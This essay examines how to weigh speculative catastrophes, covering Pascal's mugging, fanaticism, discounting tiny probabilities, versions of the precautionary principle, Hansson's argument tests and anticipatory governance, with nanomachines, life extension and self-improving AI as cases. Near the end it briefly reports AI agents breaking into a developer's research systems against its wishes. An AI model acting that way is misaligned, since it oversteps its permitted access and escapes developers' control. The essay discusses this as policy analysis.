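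An expected-value calculation multiplies the probability of an outcome by its size, so an unlikely scenario can dominate a decision if enough is at stake. The philosopher Huw Price turns this into a safety rule in *Big bang, low bar*: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

### One safeguard at five probabilities

Suppose a government can buy a safeguard against an accident with a new technology. The accident would do €500 billion of damage. The safeguard costs €10 million and removes 2 per cent of the risk. If p is the probability of the accident, B the damage, s the share of the risk removed and c the cost, the expected gain from the safeguard is

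p·s·B − c

With these invented figures, s·B is €10 billion, and the verdict changes with p:

| Probability of the accident | Expected damage avoided | Expected gain after the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | €1 billion | €990 million |
| 1 in 100 | €100 million | €90 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | €10 million | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | €1 million | −€9 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | €100,000 | −€9.9 million |

The safeguard is worth buying whether the probability is 5 or 50 per cent, so officials who disagree about which figure is right can still agree to buy it. If they disagree about whether the probability is 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000, they have to settle that first, because the answer determines whether the safeguard is worth buying.

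The share of the risk that a safeguard removes matters as much as the probability of the accident, but people who argue about speculative scenarios often leave it out. If nobody knows what would cause the accident, the safeguard might remove only 0.002 per cent of the risk. It would then prevent at most €10 million of damage, so even if the accident were certain, the safeguard could only break even.

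A larger loss lowers the break-even probability. If the damage were €500 trillion, several times the world's annual output, the original safeguard would break even at a probability of one in a million. The formula has no upper limit on damage, so someone who also counted the loss of all future generations might make the figure a million times higher, and the safeguard would then break even at one in a trillion.

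### Pascal's Mugging and fanaticism

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, tells a story about where this can lead. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway and offers to repay him many times over the next day. Pascal refuses, because he thinks the man is less likely to pay the more he promises. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and would keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and Pascal's expected gain is

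10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days

He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with the name "Pascal's Mugging".

Pascal gave the same probability to every possible promise, which let the mugger choose the promise afterwards. If he had lowered the probability in proportion to the size of the promise, a bigger promise would never have improved the offer. This defence works well against strangers who can name any figure, but less well when the size of the stakes has some independent basis, such as the number of people who could live if humanity survives. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* takes advantage of this by asking only for a pint and appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it.

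Decision theorists call the general problem fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor choosing between two charities to receive $2,000. One would certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future, in the slim hope of making infinitely many blissful artificial lives possible. Expected value theory favours the second charity even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the first could save a billion people.

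The problem arises even when all values are finite. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a probability ε of V is better than v for certain. Expected value theory implies this whenever value has no upper limit, because V only has to be greater than v/ε.

### The devil's fifty thousand trades

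Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks good because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night. The chance of getting anything had fallen to a half after about 690 trades, to a tenth after 2,300, and to less than one in 10²¹ by the end.

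Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unpleasant features. A *reckless* theory ranks a minute chance of a large enough prize above any sure thing. A *timid* theory implies that, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny fall in its probability. A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Unless a theory is timid, a large enough increase in the prize can always more than make up for a slight fall in its probability. Repeating this trade leads from a sure prize to a minute chance of an enormous one. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank the last gamble above the first, which makes it reckless.

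The simplest way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, so that beyond some point extra years or lives add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas object that how close the world is to the ceiling could then depend on events far away. For example, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people might have only trivial value because many good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

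They also give the example of a raffle that offers a 10 per cent chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Someone alters the machine so that it saves 10,000 people when it works, but it now has a 1 per cent chance of failing, in which case it saves 999. This is clearly an improvement. Suppose the machine is altered a thousand times in all, each time saving ten times as many people when it works and one fewer when it fails, with the failure rate staying at 1 per cent. The final machine saves an astronomical number of people with a probability of 9.9 per cent and nobody otherwise. Anyone who accepts every step has accepted a slightly lower probability in return for a larger prize, which a timid theory sometimes forbids.

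The other responses have problems too. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, could pay to get the first ticket back and then start trading again, losing money every round. According to Beckstead and Thomas, reckless theories conflict with plausible rules for preferring an option that does better however things turn out. These theories also rank any chance of an infinite reward above every guaranteed finite one.

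Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, suggests a reason not to let the trilemma upset ordinary decisions. A decision theory might be reliable except at extremely low probabilities and extremely high values, just as a physical theory can work well in most conditions but fail at extremely high speeds. This seems right for the government with its €10 million safeguard, whose decision is far less extreme than the devil's last trade. But physicists can say at what speeds their simpler theory fails, and the comparison would be more useful if it came with a similar way to tell where the extreme range begins.

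Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and argues that denying it is worse. He grants that it seems absurd to give up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of something better, but doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, and many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, including some in ancient Egypt.

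The psychological evidence weakens both the objection to fanaticism and the case for it. If people cannot tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000,000, their feeling that the devil's 40,000th trade improves on the 39,999th is also weak evidence, and arguments from a long series of trades rely on that feeling. Wilkinson's other arguments rely less on such judgements, so the debate remains open. Anyone who finds fanaticism too implausible to accept can reasonably treat some dependence on distant events as the lesser problem.

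### Ignoring sufficiently small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues for a simpler solution, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise, he warns, people who maximize expected utility may end up poor and "on death's door". The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli made the same suggestion in 1714.

Supporters of ignoring very small probabilities disagree about where to set the threshold. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, which was then the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a danger that reasonable people ignored. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton has suggested one in 2 quadrillion and regards the threshold as partly subjective. His figure is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's,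 but it would still justify refusing to hand over the wallet in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment.

The most serious objection to ignoring small probabilities is that doing so can exclude every possible outcome of a choice. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game in which a player receives a whole number of dollars chosen at random between −1 and some large number N. If N is 10 million, the player wins about $5 million on average and can lose at most one dollar. But each outcome has a probability of about one in 10 million, so a player who ignores any outcome less likely than one in a million has no reason to play.

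Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes. A player with the same threshold would set aside roughly the ten best and ten worst results of Pruss's game and value it by the rest, still at about $5 million. The repaired rule is more sensible, but they point out that it is still a form of timidity and has the drawbacks of timidity.

Small risks also add up. Driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million chance of death, so a single mile carries about one in 500 million. A driver who ignored risks that small, and considered each mile separately, would never put on a seatbelt. Ignoring tiny chances also threatens large-scale cooperation. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, argued that a person who ignored them while aiming to maximise expected benefit would have no reason to vote. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, concludes that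 it is hard to find a rule that counts against the usual projects for protecting the distant future but not against seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used the seatbelt comparison in a 2025 defence of strong longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter most. They argued that acting on a one in a million chance isn't fanatical, since sensible people wear seatbelts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online reply, objects that wearing a seatbelt requires almost no sacrifice, whereas a fanatic will sacrifice any amount. It also defends Monton's approach by judging repeated choices together. A lifetime of driving carries about a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal crash, which is easily high enough to justify wearing a seatbelt.

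The reply does not reject longtermism, however. Greaves and MacAskill estimated, on what they considered cautious assumptions, that $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 100,000. The reply's author thinks no plausible threshold would exclude a chance that large. But Buffon's threshold would exclude it and Condorcet's would only just let it through, so the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of threshold, which nobody has a principled way to make.

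Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* makes a better case for ignoring some tiny probabilities, arguing that the evidence is usually too coarse to establish them. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers from a one in a quintillion chance, yet the mugger's offer is worth taking only at the higher probability. A planner may then reasonably round both to zero. This doesn't require a universal threshold. A lottery organiser knows the exact odds of each ticket and has no reason to round them, however small they are.

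### When the argument itself may be wrong

Somebody has to supply the probability in all these calculations, usually by means of an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is only the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound, and write P(X|A) for the probability of X given A. Then

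P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose too that, even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The result is

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so a more precise version of the same calculation would hardly help.

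One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a model in which journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. High stakes do not prevent mistakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

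Their main example is the safety of particle accelerators. Physicists had calculated that an American collider had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of creating a kind of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would mean a 0.3 per cent chance that it failed. The argument did have a gap. Like Hansson's argument about the Large Hadron Collider, it relied on the harmlessness of natural collisions in space. But observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so the survival of their own planet is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

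Independent arguments can reduce the remaining doubt. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way. The study argued that any microscopic black holes should evaporate, and then showed that if they did not, dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

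The weak point of the method is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is often close to a guess. If the planner in the example lowers that guess from one in a thousand to one in a million, the corrected risk is only two in a billion. The formula therefore shows that a report alone cannot justify extreme confidence, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the real risk.

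The correction may also seem to help Pascal's mugger, who reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible". Pascal's estimate of one in 10 quadrillion depends on his own reasoning, and even a slight chance of a mistake could be much larger than that. Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry, that their method would forbid people to drop a pencil in case it destroyed the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism for such a disaster, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause it, so the two possibilities cancel out.

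The same formula limits confidence in arguments *for* a scenario. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Suppose his argument makes one 99 per cent likely if it is sound, that it has an even chance of being sound, and that an explosion would otherwise be 10 per cent likely. The probability is then

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 ≈ 55 per cent

If the argument has only a one in ten chance of being sound, the result is about 19 per cent. Neither figure is close to "unquestionably", but a government could not dismiss either as negligible. The correction pulls very high and very low estimates towards what a person would believe without the argument, and changes moderate estimates much less.

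### Tiny probabilities and substantial ones

Pascal agrees that the mugger is almost certainly lying, and Wilkinson's donor knows that the positronium research will almost certainly fail. Good's calculation about an ultraintelligent machine has the same form, since it broke even at a one in a billion chance of success. The objection from fanaticism applies to all three gambles, because only the size of the possible benefit makes them attractive.

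Most people who want governments to prepare for dangerous AI claim probabilities of disaster that are "very far from tiny", as Price says in reply to the comparison with Pascal's Mugging. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The lower figure is about 1 in 260, nearly forty times Buffon's threshold. Some forecasters have since moved their dates for superhuman AI much earlier. Rejecting fanaticism doesn't show that such estimates are unjustified, so someone who rejects them has to show that separately.

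Price's example is a dispute of this kind. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated about 1 in 100 launches. A risk of 1 in 100 was clearly serious, even without a theory of tiny probabilities, so the question was whose estimate had better support. Over the whole shuttle program, two of 135 flights ended in fatal losses, or about 1 in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

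The AI estimates rest on much less evidence than the engineers' figure did. Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth in machine intelligence suggest they may be too high, but there is also evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Price argues that sceptics bear most of the burden of proof because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe would do so much harm. This is a good argument for investigating the risk, but it does not by itself justify any particular precaution, since a ban or a long delay can also do great harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

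He then suggests using commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Airlines can demonstrate this level of safety because they make tens of millions of flights a year. A developer of a new kind of AI would have to rely largely on argument. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, even an argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would meet the limit only if the chance of disaster, if the argument was flawed, was below 1 in 10,000. A regulator who adopted this standard would in practice demand several independent lines of evidence before approving anything.

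Even when a scenario has a substantial probability, a particular measure may have only a tiny chance of making a difference. If $1 billion reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, a $10 donation proportionally reduces it by about one in 10 trillion, and the donor faces the problem of fanaticism again. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends judging the donation as part of everything humanity spends on the problem. A reader replied that this works better for seatbelts, because drivers control all of their own journeys, while donors have little influence over what everyone else gives. A finance ministry that controls the whole billion can judge it as a single decision, but it still needs evidence that the money would reduce the risk as much as its advocates claim.

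## Telling a serious possibility from a mere one

Judging whether a safeguard is worthwhile requires some idea of how likely the accident is. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because many valves have failed before, but there is no such record for machines that copy themselves or people who do not age. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) describes such cases as decisions under "great uncertainty". Decision-makers may not know what their options are, what each could lead to, which experts to trust or how they would value the results.

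Officials often know only that an outcome is a mere possibility, meaning that nobody has ruled it out but there is no specific positive evidence for it. Countless outcomes are possible in this sense, so they need another way to choose which to act on.

### Forms of the precautionary principle

Many governments turn to the precautionary principle, which began in Swedish and West German environmental policy in the late 1960s. *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* (Clarke, 2009) shows that its versions differ greatly. At Rio in 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This weak version rules out one reason for delay, but still lets a government weigh costs against benefits or do nothing for a different reason.

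In 1994, delegates at a European conference on the seas adopted a strong version of the precautionary principle. They declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it, whatever its benefits. Participants in a 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. That rule is weak if proposers only have to show that the benefits exceed the risks, but very strong if they have to show that there is no risk of serious harm.

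According to Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle. A damage condition specifies the harm, a knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy specifies what they should do. Turner and Hartzell add that "precaution" can mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage or preparing to repair it. These differences matter for speculative scenarios because some precautions may not work in them. A company worried about losing control of a machine can decline to build it, keep it on secure computers or restrict what it can operate, but a plan to repair the damage afterwards would do little good if the machine is already out of control.

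### Why forbidding every danger also forbids doing nothing

Manson's "catastrophe principle" combines the gravest harm with the weakest knowledge condition. If an activity could possibly lead to catastrophe, people must take a precaution against it. But the precaution could also lead to catastrophe. A ban on self-improving AI might prevent a disaster, or it might prevent the invention of a machine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Nobody can rule out either outcome, so the principle forbids both developing self-improving AI and banning it.

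Manson compares this with a well-known objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, because they give up little by believing and could gain an immense reward. The objection is that some other god might punish that belief. Clarke gives the example of Thor admitting to heaven only those who believe in him and no other god.

The same difficulty arises in ordinary policy. Manson imagines the United States cutting its carbon emissions to avoid a climate disaster. The cuts might cause a depression, then chaos, then a dictatorship, so a strong precautionary principle rules them out too. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, similarly points out that strict testing of medicines protects patients from a harmful drug but may keep an effective one from people it would have saved. Clarke thinks people overlook the contradiction partly because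 they apply the principle to one proposal at a time, and partly because a vivid danger distracts them from others.

In the climate example, there is far more evidence that warming does harm than that emission cuts lead to dictatorship, so the paradox does not make the two sides equal. But anyone who relies on this difference has to give up the idea that mere possibility is enough.

John Weckert and James Moor, writing about nanotechnology, tried to escape the paradox by ranking duties. The duty not to harm people is generally stronger than the duty to help them, and the duty to prevent harm from one's own past conduct lies in between. A regulator could then block a device that might injure patients even if it might also cure some. Clarke replies that the ranking fails when the duties on both sides are of the same kind. For example, the American government helped cause climate change, but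 it also helped create the social conditions in which deep emission cuts might cause unrest. The ranking also has exceptions. If a well-meaning passer-by is about to set off a bomb, it seems right to knock him out with a rock to save everyone nearby.

### Choosing by the worst case

Stephen Gardiner's version avoids the paradox by comparing options. His rule, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This gives an answer whenever people can rank the worst outcomes.

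Applied everywhere, the rule would be absurd. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker who can keep a dull, badly paid job or fly to Chicago for a much better one. The plane might crash, so the rule favours the dull job. Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions:

1. The decision-makers have no probabilities they can trust.
2. They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
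3. The other options have outcomes they could hardly accept.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

An invented example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose a cautious option guarantees a value of 90, while a bold one yields 100 if it goes well and −1,000 if it goes badly. If p is the unknown probability that it goes badly, the bold option is worth

100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p

on average. This exceeds 90 only if p is below about 0.9 per cent, and someone without trustworthy probabilities can hardly be sure of that. But if the cautious option guarantees only 10, the bold one is better at any probability up to about 8 per cent, and refusing it may mean giving up a great deal.

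Clarke objects that this condition excludes many of the disputes in which people appeal to precaution. Opponents of genetically modified crops, for example, argue that the crops are unlikely to feed everyone and that other methods could, not that feeding everyone matters little. The objection is sound, but it shows only that Gardiner's rule is narrow. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single rule can capture precaution, preferring a collection of practices modelled on navigation.

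The fourth condition matters most for speculative scenarios, and Gardiner admits that he has found no principled way to separate realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones.

### How much evidence a threat needs

Turner and Hartzell explain why it is so hard to tell serious possibilities from mere ones. If the slightest indication of harm counts as a threat, the precautionary principle applies to every risky activity, but if a threat requires solid evidence, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

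The European Commission treats a possibility as serious when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern". In *Taking a precautionary approach to nanotechnology*, O’Mathúna (2011) applies this standard to carbon nanotubes, microscopic cylinders of carbon. Manufacturers were producing 500 tons of them a year by 2008. A 2009 review found no data on how much people were exposed to, but it found 21 studies of animals and tissues, most of which reported significant damage. The tubes resemble asbestos fibres in shape, and in some animal studies they caused mesothelioma, a cancer whose symptoms may appear only 30 to 40 years after persistent exposure to asbestos.

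O'Mathúna concludes that this justified protective equipment, controls on workers' exposure and further toxicity studies, and that the rules should change as evidence came in. The campaigning organisation ETC Group wanted much more, including a worldwide moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles in laboratories and new products. If such a moratorium had lasted and covered fatty particles, it would have stopped work that later went into the Covid-19 vaccines. The milder measures had far smaller drawbacks and still dealt with the specific danger for which there was evidence.

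### Hansson's tests

Most speculative technologies have no evidence like the nanotube studies. Hansson therefore examines arguments that rely on possibility alone, which have the form "A can lead to B, B would be bad, so do not do A" or "A can lead to B, B would be good, so do A".

Arguments from a mere possibility are sometimes convincing. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously listen, because he loses nothing by putting the pistol down. Hansson contrasts this with a demand to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, because they might prove toxic after many years of use. This demand is much weaker, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

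Hansson turns this difference into a test of alternative effects. An argument based on a possible effect of a technology fails if the same technology has another possible effect that is at least as plausible and important and favours the opposite decision. For example, armies might use insect-sized flying robots for attacks, but they might also use them to gather intelligence, which could make war less likely if each side knew more about the other. A critic could reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and Hansson leaves the dispute open. Defeating an argument against a technology in this way does not show that anyone should develop it.

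In his test of alternative causes, people consider whether something comparable could happen just as easily without the technology. Critics warned of a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology, but any useful new technology could create such a divide, including one funded in its place. Enthusiasts said nanotechnology might make it cheap to remove salt from seawater. Since nobody could say which technology would achieve this, the hope was a reason to support research in general, not nanotechnology in particular.

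The test of alternative causes can mislead when dangers add up. Suppose a new technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and an existing one has an unrelated 1 per cent chance of causing an equally bad disaster. As Hansson formulates the test, the existing danger defeats the argument against the new technology, because a comparable disaster is just as plausible without it. But adopting the new technology raises the chance of at least one disaster from 1 to 1.99 per cent. The test works for the nano divide because money withheld from nanotechnology would go to something else with a similar effect, but it works less well when refusing a technology would mean one fewer danger.

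For arguments that survive both tests, Hansson lists three further criteria in a note: novelty, "lack of spatial and temporal limitations", and "interference with complex systems in balance". If a technology is novel, past experience is a poor guide to it. If its effects have no limits in space or time, people may be unable to contain a mistake, and if it disturbs a complex system, such as an ecosystem, they may not see the mistake coming. All three indicate how bad a surprise could be, but none shows that the technology will work. That requires scientific evidence, which Hansson combines with argument analysis in his 2020 paper on neuroethics to defeat claims about remote possibilities.

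### Checking the claims inside a vision

Armin Grunwald thought that Nordmann and Rip, who had called for less speculation, confused applied ethics, which advises on decisions, with philosophy that explores visions of the future and can do so without recommending anything. He proposed calling such work on nanotechnology "explorative philosophy". He agreed with the critics of speculation that people needed "criteria and procedures" for telling it from more plausible futures.

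*Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011) separates three claims that promoters of a technology usually present together: that it will work, that people will use it as intended, and that it will meet a real need. One example is a chip with which men could test their own sperm at home. Its Dutch developers said that it would count the cells by detecting small changes in electrical resistance, that men would find it less awkward than going to a laboratory, and that it would help some of the more than 10,000 couples a year who seek treatment for infertility. Each claim could be false even if the other two were true. The user would learn only whether the test had worked and would then get the result from a gynaecologist, so a man who wanted his sperm count straight away might prefer a different test, however accurate the chip was.

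Lucivero and colleagues advise ethicists to check a claim that a technology will work by asking who is making it, to whom and for what purpose. Scientists who need funding have reasons to sound confident in public. In laboratories and scientific journals they have to convince other specialists, so ethicists should also look at what they say there.

Lucivero and colleagues think claims about feasibility are often overconfident, while claims about desirability are often too cautious because the people making them assume that values will stay the same. Ethicists therefore need to question whether a technology is feasible and imagine how people's values might change.

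Because nobody can yet check whether a claim is true, they call it plausible if a particular audience, with its own background knowledge, finds it convincing. The weakness of this method is that a well-informed audience can be wrong. An ethicist who had relied on the superforecasters in 2022 would have dismissed the possibility that AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad, which it did three years later.

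### Whether to anticipate the future at all

Supporters of anticipatory governance want researchers, officials and the public to discuss possible futures while a technology is still easy to change. They face a problem David Collingridge described in 1980. People can redirect a technology early on, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too well established to change.

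Nordmann first criticised ethicists for turning an "if" into a "then", and later came to doubt the whole project. He argues in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* that people can prepare without knowing what the future will be like. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant, and pilots practise for engine failure in a thunderstorm. They can do this because versions of these events have already happened in the world as it is.

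Nordmann repeats his objection to judging a future transformed by new technology by present values. He adds that treating the future as something to design encourages a dangerous illusion of control over history, which results from accidents and politics as well as intentions. Looking too far ahead can also hide what is already happening. Fracking, an old idea, surprised policymakers while they were studying the latest science for clues to the future energy supply. Nordmann is happy for people to imagine other worlds, as long as they treat them as proposals to judge, like the old utopias, and not as previews of what will happen.

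Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, replies that Nordmann's criticism relies on too narrow an idea of anticipation. He distinguishes four approaches: predictivist, strategic, exploratory and critical-hermeneutic. The criticism applies most to the predictivist approach. Urueña favours the critical-hermeneutic approach, in which people examine the images of the future that already influence decisions and argue openly about whether those futures are plausible and desirable. He thinks this can counteract the illusion of control, and that Nordmann's worries are therefore a reason to anticipate in this way rather than to stop anticipating.

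Urueña and Nordmann disagree partly about the word "anticipation". Urueña applies it to thought experiments, while Nordmann approves of thought experiments but doesn't call them anticipation. The more important issue is how to prepare for something without precedent. Nordmann's advice is more widely useful than it may seem, because companies already know how to isolate computers and withdraw passwords, and those skills would help against a misbehaving AI agent whether or not anyone can describe a world with superintelligence. But preparing only on the basis of past accidents would have left people unprepared for the atomic bomb, which physicists foresaw from a specific discovery.

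### Three scenarios compared

The table applies the tests to three scenarios as they stood in December 2026.

| Test | Self-replicating nanomachines | Indefinite lifespan | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific evidence | Living cells copy themselves, but nobody has built a nanomachine that feeds and copies itself in the open | Scientists have slowed ageing in animals, but not in people | AI does part of AI research, but nobody knows how far the gains would build on one another |
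| Choosing by the worst case | Suits a ban on free-roaming replicators, but not a ban on nanotechnology | Unsuitable, because people care a great deal about the gains | Suits cheap safeguards better than a long halt |
| Equally plausible opposite effects | Few for free-roaming replicators, many for nanotechnology | Many | Many |
| Same result without the technology | Altered organisms might do similar harm | Unclear which technology would succeed | Likely if one company stops, unlikely if all do |
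| Novel, unlimited and disturbing to complex systems | All three | Novel and disturbing to society, but slow | All three |
| Feasible, useful and desirable | Unproven, mostly useless and undesirable | Unproven, but many people would want it | Partly demonstrated and already useful, but of disputed desirability |

The tests give the most conflicting results for nanomachines. Machines that copied themselves and fed on living things would be new, hard to contain and disastrous for ecosystems, so they meet all of Hansson's further criteria. Yet there is less evidence for them than for self-improving AI. IEET's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology* concluded that science could not yet say whether such a machine was even theoretically possible, and that a strict precautionary principle would prohibit the research. It also called the design "quite difficult and mostly useless",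 which suggests a much narrower remedy. A rule against building free-roaming replicators would do almost no harm, because hardly anyone has a good use for them, whereas a ban on nanotechnology would have led to deaths. Regulators could word the rule to cover any self-copying product that might spread out of control, including "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria made from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules.

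People in these debates usually present indefinite lifespan as a promised benefit. It fails as an argument for funding nanotechnology for the same reason cheap desalination does, because no one knows which field would deliver it. Research on the biology of ageing has a better claim because of the animal experiments. Opponents who warn of dictators who never grow old also rely on a mere possibility. People who expected to live for centuries might take more care of the climate, and no one has evidence about which effect would be stronger.

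The effects of longer lives would also arrive slowly. The oldest people alive are under 120, so even if a perfect treatment appeared tomorrow, nobody could turn 200 for about eighty years. Governments would have decades to change pensions, inheritance and limits on terms of office, which makes early precaution unnecessary. Thinking about these changes early may still be useful, because both promoters and critics tend to imagine 300-year-olds with today's ideas about marriage and careers.

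Self-improving AI meets all three of Hansson's further criteria and also has specific evidence behind it. The agents that broke into OpenAI's research systems in July showed that AI can act against its developers' wishes, though not that it could permanently escape human control. AI has also already produced valuable results in mathematics, which is good evidence on the other side. Hansson designed his tests for arguments without such evidence. His condition that the opposite effect be "not less plausible" is meant to stop people from using a mere possibility to override what they know about probabilities. We can therefore use his tests to find weak arguments about AI, but we still need to estimate the risk.

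The result of the test of alternative causes also depends on who is deciding. If one company stops, its rivals may build the same machine a few months later, so the possibility of disaster is a weak argument for stopping alone. It is a much stronger argument for an agreement among all the leading developers, which would leave nobody to build the machine. People who call a pause pointless and people who call it essential may therefore agree about the technology and disagree only about whether developers can reach such an agreement.

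The tests conflict much less when the remedy requires little sacrifice. Securing computers and building a reliable way to shut down an AI system would give up few of the system's benefits, so it makes sense to do both on moderate evidence. A ten-year halt to AI research might prevent grave harm that is hard to contain, but it fails Gardiner's second condition because it would also delay medical and scientific advances that people care about a great deal. No test specifies how much evidence would justify such a sacrifice. A government considering a halt would still have to estimate the probability of disaster and how much the halt would reduce it.

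## Decisions that have given weight to speculative scenarios

Scientists, companies and governments have already had to decide how to respond to some speculative scenarios, usually with much less evidence than they wanted. Their decisions about nanomachines, mirror-image bacteria and AI differed greatly in cost and in how easy they were to reverse.

### Grey goo

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could develop these technologies without rare materials or large factories. One of his examples was grey goo, the runaway nanomachines that Drexler had described in 1986.

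Little evidence supported this fear, since nobody knew how to build such a machine. Joy relied partly on Moore's law, which he had learned might continue until about 2030 with molecular electronics. Computers would then be a million times as powerful as in 2000, and he expected that power to make dangerous designs possible. Computing power has grown greatly since then, but nobody has built a self-copying nanomachine. Joy recommended "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research leading to them, with inspections like those for weapons treaties.

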